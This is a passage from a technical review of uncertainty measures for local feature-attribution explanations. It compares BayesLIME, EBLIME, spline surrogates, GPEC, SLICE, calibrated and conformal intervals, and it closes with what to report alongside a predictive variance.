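Rerunning the experiments could identify the cause. Slack and colleagues published their code, and its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *modeling-uncertainty-local-explainability*, lists LIME 0.2.0.1 as a dependency. The repository includes the COMPAS data, and its tabular experiments run on a laptop. A researcher could compute the reference importances from 10,000 perturbations, once with LIME and once with BayesLIME, and check the same intervals against both. If coverage falls only against LIME's values, the two programs estimate different quantities, but if it falls against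 both, BayesLIME's intervals are at fault.

#### What makes EBLIME's coverage high

It is also uncertain whether the random ridge parameter accounts for EBLIME's better coverage, because EBLIME and BayesLIME use different priors on σ². EBLIME's inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior is n₀ = 2 and σ₀² = 1 in BayesLIME's notation. The 2021 table has no entry for this prior, but n₀ = 1 and σ₀² = 1 gave 98.6 per cent coverage on the digit 4, with N = 100 and λ fixed at 1. EBLIME's coverage for the same digit and sample size was 99.0 per cent. This suggests that a stronger prior on σ² would have given BayesLIME much the same coverage at this sample size.

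Such a prior adds 2/N to the residual scale, which is 0.02 at N = 100 and 0.005 at N = 400, so its effect should fade as the sample grows. EBLIME's coverage was indeed lower at N = 400 than at N = 100 on 14 of the 15 datasets, and it stayed at 100 per cent on the other.

At N = 400, the prior on σ² may not be enough to explain EBLIME's 97.4 per cent coverage. If the bulldog offset is two standard deviations by then, an interval has to be about twice as wide as BayesLIME's to reach that coverage. The prior can double the width only if the residual scale is below about 0.0016, which corresponds to a typical weighted error of 0.04. Low proximity weights make that possible, but it is far from certain. The ridge parameter would help little, because with an average weight of 0.5 and 400 perturbations, even λ = 1 shrinks the importances by only about 2 per cent. If neither prior is responsible,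 the explanation may be that EBLIME's program shares settings with the LIME program that supplied the truth.

Zhong and colleagues did not run BayesLIME with n₀ = 2 and σ₀² = 1, a comparison that would have separated the effect of the prior on σ² from that of λ. The re-test is good evidence that BayesLIME's coverage can fail with larger samples, but without that comparison it is weak evidence for EBLIME's explanation of the failure.

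### Testing against a known gradient

Slack and Zhong both took a linear fit as the truth. Ahn and colleagues used a function with a known formula, so they could test intervals against its actual gradient, or against the change in output when a single feature changes. The function is

S = sin(a·x₁) · cos(b·x₂) · tan(1/(1 + (x₁ − x₂)²))

where x₁ and x₂ lie between −5 and 5, and a and b are categorical features with the values 1, 2 and 3. The paper describes the function as undefined in places and approaching infinity in others. As printed it does neither, because the tangent's argument never exceeds 1 and S stays between −1.56 and 1.56. The function is still hard to approximate, because it rises and falls many times and changes completely with a and b.

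The methods used a fixed sample, typically of 2,000 points, with no further queries. Ahn and colleagues fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 4 in BayesLIME instead of straight lines, so that its linearity would not put it at a disadvantage. For each combination of settings, they built intervals for the importance of x₁ at 250 points and recorded their coverage and average width.

BayesLIME's coverage stayed below 0.8 unless its intervals were impractically wide. The bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the polynomial to random subsets of the nearest points, reached higher coverage with a gradual increase in width. Classical regression intervals did as well as the bootstrap up to a coverage of about 0.8, then widened with little gain in coverage.

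Ahn and colleagues give two reasons why the bootstrap did better than the classical intervals. First, bootstrap intervals don't have to be centred on the estimate, so they can extend further on the side where the truth lies. Second, the classical intervals covered best with moderate neighbourhoods and high-degree polynomials. These settings leave few degrees of freedom and make the result depend heavily on the estimate being close to the truth. BayesLIME's Student-t intervals are also symmetric around the estimate, so the first reason applies to them too.

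BayesLIME assumes that the user can query the black box without limit, so Ahn and colleagues do not regard the comparison as like for like. They say they want to show that leading methods may stop being appropriate when the user loses access to the model, not that the bootstrap is better in general. They also acknowledge that BayesLIME might exceed 0.8 at settings between the ones they tried.

The lack of query access matters a great deal here. If 2,000 points are spread evenly over the square, the 64 nearest to an input fill a circle with a radius of about 1. When a is 3, the sine wave completes a quarter of its period in about half that distance. A user with query access could sample much closer to the input, where even a straight line fits well. The result is therefore stronger evidence about fixed datasets than about BayesLIME's normal use.

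Ahn and colleagues could plot the coverage of bootstrap intervals against their width only because they knew the true gradient. A user with a real black box can measure the width but not the coverage, and the settings that gave 90 per cent coverage on this function might give much less on another.

*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) also tests Bayesian intervals against importances known from a formula, but it uses a different measure of importance: the expected squared change in the prediction when one feature is replaced with values that are plausible given the other features. The black box is fixed, and the uncertainty comes from using a finite dataset to learn which values are plausible. The paper reports coverage and width at nominal levels of 50, 80, 90 and 95 per cent. Testing only the 95 per cent level could miss a posterior with the wrong shape, because its intervals can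 have the right width at one level and the wrong width at another.

LUCID has no linear surrogate, so its results do not apply to BayesLIME. Wang and colleagues estimate the distribution of plausible values with a flexible Bayesian model built from decision trees. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true importance as the data grow, which rules out a fixed offset in the limit. The proof does not replace a coverage test, because a posterior can converge to the right value while its intervals are too narrow at every sample size.

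## Other measures for what the variance leaves out

Knab and colleagues point out that an unstable explanation does not show whether the explanation method or the black box causes the instability. The predictive variance does not show this either, because it averages the misfit and takes the black box's output as given. EBLIME and the bootstrap of Ahn and colleagues change the intervals around the importances but don't separate these causes. Other measures address the causes one at a time, and usually require more data, more computation or a new setting to choose.

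### Curvature near the input

To find out whether a linear explanation is adequate, a user can fit a more flexible surrogate in the same neighbourhood and see how much the error falls. UnRAvEL's Gaussian process is one candidate. BMB-LIME and HF-LIME use splines, which are built from pairs of hinge functions of a feature x:

max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x)

The first is zero below the point t, called a knot, and rises above it. The second does the reverse. The fitting algorithm adds such terms, which let the slope change at each knot, and products of them, which let features interact.

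Shrestha and colleagues built HF-LIME by combining splines with LEMON's method of sampling directly from the kernel. They measured each surrogate's error on 50,000 fresh points per neighbourhood. HF-LIME's root mean squared error was on average 65 per cent below LIME's and 32 per cent below LEMON's. LEMON uses a linear surrogate, and its error was already 47 per cent below LIME's, so better sampling accounts for much of the gain.

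The comparison with LEMON is the useful one for measuring curvature, because the two methods differ only in the surrogate:

| Black box and dataset | Kernel width | Error, linear (LEMON) | Error, splines (HF-LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Neural network, wine | 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| Naive Bayes, liver patients | 1 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Neural network, breast cancer | 4.2 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

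Splines reduced the linear surrogate's error by three quarters for the random forest. They barely reduced it for the liver patients, which could mean that splines can't fit the remaining error either. In the last row, the splines had a higher error than the linear surrogate, although the paper states that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every setting.

Unlike HF-LIME, which gives no uncertainty for its importances, *BMB-LIME* (Hung and Lee, 2024) models the uncertainty of each feature's contribution in a Bayesian framework. It also averages splines over bootstrap samples. Hung and Lee report over 89 per cent consistency in feature contributions and in Jaccard similarity across real and simulated datasets. Their main fidelity result is harder to interpret, because the abstract calls the adjusted R² "statistically significant by at least 80.5 percent".

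Splines also make feature importance harder to define. HF-LIME aggregates the coefficients of all the terms that involve a feature, but adding them can be badly misleading. For example, max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) is a straight line with slope 1, yet its two coefficients add up to zero. The slope of the fitted surrogate at the input is a safer measure. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* instead anchors a piecewise linear effect for each feature at the explained input. In the earlier example of a border with slopes of −0.8 and 0.3 on either side, a knot at the input would recover both slopes, whereas the linear fit gave −0.25.

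For images, a hinge function of a single on/off switch is linear, so splines can help only through products of these functions. One product term would fit the bicycle example exactly. The user has to allow such products, limit the number of terms, and still choose a kernel width.

### A complicated decision boundary

GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation UnCertainty) considers how an explanation relates to those of similar inputs. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* argues that earlier methods, including BayesLIME, treat an explainer as a function approximator and measure only its approximation error. Two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels might get the same diagnosis but different top features, because the classifier's decision boundary winds between them. Both explanations could be accurate and have narrow credible intervals, yet a doctor would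 be wrong to generalise from either.

GPEC works in four steps:

1. The user explains a set of reference inputs with any method, such as KernelSHAP.
2. The user samples points on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output is ½, and estimates the distances between them along the boundary.
3. The similarity of two inputs is the average of exp(−λ · distance) over pairs of boundary points, where points near the two inputs count most.
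4. A Gaussian process with this similarity as its kernel models the explanations, one feature at a time.

The uncertainty at an input x is the process's variance there:

k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

K holds the similarities among the reference inputs, k holds their similarities to x, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the explainer's own variances. BayesLIME's variance for an importance can go straight into Σ, so GPEC can supplement the Bayesian surrogate instead of replacing it. A winding boundary lengthens the distances and lowers the similarities, so the reference explanations carry less information about x. (The abstract gives the opposite direction, but the paper's theorem proves that similarity falls.)

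The main experiment tested whether the average uncertainty fell when black boxes were made simpler by stronger regularisation. The table compares no regularisation with the strongest setting.

| Dataset | GPEC | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.097 → 0.095 | 0.037 → 0.037 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.098 → 0.093 | 0.031 → 0.031 |
| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.045 | 0.019 → 0.018 |
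| MNIST | 0.236 → 0.078 | 2.452 → 0.737 | 0.025 → 0.008 |

The tabular results support the argument, although BayesLIME's uncertainty nearly halved on German Credit. On MNIST, all three measures fell by about two thirds. A simpler network is probably easier to fit with a linear surrogate, which lowers the residual scale, so BayesLIME's uncertainty does respond to complexity. Because the experiment has no ground truth, it shows that GPEC responds to regularisation but can't show whether its values are the right size.

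Once trained, GPEC took 0.11 seconds for 100 census inputs, against 91 seconds for BayesLIME. Most of the computation is in the training, which needs the reference explanations and the boundary samples. The user also has to set λ and a second parameter that controls how quickly the influence of boundary points falls off with distance. GPEC applies only to classifiers, and it does not capture curvature away from the boundary.

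### Signs and ranks in a second run

Many users look only at which regions count for or against a label, and in what order. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, measure the stability of the signs with an entropy. If a region's importance is positive in a share p of repeated runs,

sign entropy = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A region's sign entropy is 0 if its sign never changes across runs and 1 if both signs are equally common. A region that is positive in 95 per cent of runs has a sign entropy of 0.29.

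The Bayesian surrogate already gives a rough estimate of how often an importance would change sign in a second run. If its intervals have the right width and the prior matters little, the difference between a feature's estimated importances in two runs of the same size has a standard deviation √2 times that of the posterior. An importance whose 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero would then change sign in about 8 per cent of second runs.

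SLICE removes unstable regions by refitting the surrogate to 10,000 bootstrap samples of the perturbations, dropping the regions whose coefficients change sign, and repeating. It also blurs regions instead of blanking them out, using the amount of blur at which a linear surrogate fits best. Bora and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of 200 combinations of image and network. It was more consistent than LIME and than BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior. Blurring alone helped more than dropping regions alone, so much of the gain comes from milder perturbations. Their score for ranks gives 80 per cent of its weight to whether the top region stays the same, so the order of the other regions is largely untested.

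*BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025) penalises sign entropy within the regression, through a prior on the coefficients, and eliminates features during the fit. The paper reports better consistency and fidelity than LIME, and results comparable to SLICE's in much less time.

Both methods produce a more stable explanation but don't measure how uncertain the original one was. They can also drop a region that the black box depends on. For example, a region might raise the output when a second region is visible and lower it by the same amount when the second is hidden. Its best linear coefficient is zero, so its estimated sign is random and both methods are likely to drop it.

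Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) independently re-tested SLICE in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*. They confirmed that it is more consistent than LIME but disputed its advantage in fidelity. LIME's highlighted regions often overlapped more with the outline of the object than SLICE's did. This overlap is also imperfect evidence of fidelity, since a network may rely on the background.

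### An uncertain black box

A user needs data beyond the classifier's outputs to tell whether its 0.9 for "French bulldog" is reliable. The method in *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) uses labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training.

For classifiers, the method uses Venn-Abers calibration. It fits two non-decreasing functions from the classifier's scores to the observed labels, once with the new photograph labeled a bulldog and once with it labeled not a bulldog. Suppose the fits group the photograph with nine calibration photographs, seven of them bulldogs. The two probabilities that it shows a bulldog are 8/10 and 7/10, and the standard formula combines them into 0.8/(1 − 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.73. The width of the interval, 0.1, depends on how many calibration photographs are in the group and would be the same if only two of the nine were bulldogs.

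The guarantee for such an interval applies to frequencies over many inputs, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability. A classifier that gave every photograph the same score would get a narrow interval around the overall share of bulldogs, even for a photograph that plainly shows a bulldog.

To find a feature's importance, the method changes that feature alone and subtracts the new calibrated probability from the original one. If the original probability is 0.73 and the new one is 0.40 with an interval from 0.35 to 0.50, the importance is 0.33 with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. The method needs no kernel or linear surrogate, but changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. In the example of the dog's eyes, hiding either eye alone leaves the output at 0.9, so both eyes would get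 an importance of zero. The method can vary features jointly if the user knows which ones to combine.

Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, reduced the average time per explanation from 0.22 to 0.002 seconds across 25 datasets by altering the calibration examples once, in advance, and fitting a separate calibrator for each feature. The fast version cannot combine features, and it omits the rules for when each importance applies. A more serious limitation is that, as the algorithm is written, each calibrator depends on the explained input only through its score. Two loan applicants with the same score therefore get the same feature importances, however different they are.

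#### Explaining the best model instead of this one

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish between auditing a trained model and learning about the process that produced the data. BayesLIME serves the first purpose. For the second, the relevant uncertainty is how much the explanation would differ for the true model, and Marx and colleagues propose three intervals for it:

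- The frequentist interval covers the explanations of every model whose training loss is close enough to the best. It needs no prior.
- The Bayesian interval comes from drawing models from the posterior, explaining each one and taking quantiles.
- The conformal interval needs only a prior. The user draws models from it, generates artificial labels with each, trains a new model on those labels, and records how far the new model's explanation is from that of the model that made the labels. A high quantile of these distances sets the width.

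They tested the intervals at a nominal level of 95 per cent on linear models with three features, two of them almost perfectly correlated. The last column gives the coverage when the prior mean was wrong.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Coverage, wrong prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (spread over refitted models) | 51% | 0.25 | – |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 | – |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 | 75% |
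| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 | 99% |

The naive row shows the risk of retraining a model several times and treating the spread of the explanations as the uncertainty. When features are correlated, the refitted models tend to share the same error, which their spread does not measure. The frequentist interval avoids this problem but is about four times as wide as the Bayesian one. The conformal interval kept its coverage under the wrong prior here, although that coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior.

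All three need the training data, and the frequentist and conformal intervals also involve repeated training. The conformal experiments on real datasets used 100 draws from the prior, with retraining for each draw. A user who can only query the black box cannot compute any of these intervals.

### What to report with a predictive variance

Such a user can still report four things that make a predictive variance easier to judge.

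The number of queries is the first thing to report alongside the variance, because credible intervals narrow as it grows, whether or not the surrogate fits. The sampling rule is also worth reporting, because focused sampling can change the best linear fit.

Researchers should report the total proximity weight of the perturbations along with the kernel width. *GLIME* shows two LIME explanations of the same image, each from 16,384 perturbations at a width of 0.25, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.38. At that width, the weights are so small that BayesLIME's prior would keep every importance practically at zero, with an equally tiny interval. Readers could recognize this problem from a total weight far below 1.

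The weighted residual error is √(Σπe²/Σπ), where e is the surrogate's error on a perturbation and π is that perturbation's weight. Unlike s², it leaves out the prior's contribution, and small weights alone do not shrink it. It has the same units as the black box's output, so a reader can compare it with the weighted standard deviation of the outputs. Computing it on fresh perturbations gives a fairer figure than computing it on the ones used in the fit.

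A rerun check can be done without new queries if the sampling is random. The user splits the perturbations into two halves, fits a surrogate to each, and counts the sign changes and the differences in the top features between them. The user can also test the width of the intervals this way. If the width is right and the prior matters little, the difference between the two estimates of a feature's importance has a standard deviation twice the posterior standard deviation from the full set of perturbations.

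In the bicycle example, the two halves of 10,000 random queries would typically give importances only about 0.01 apart, so the rerun check would miss the poor fit that the residual error reveals.
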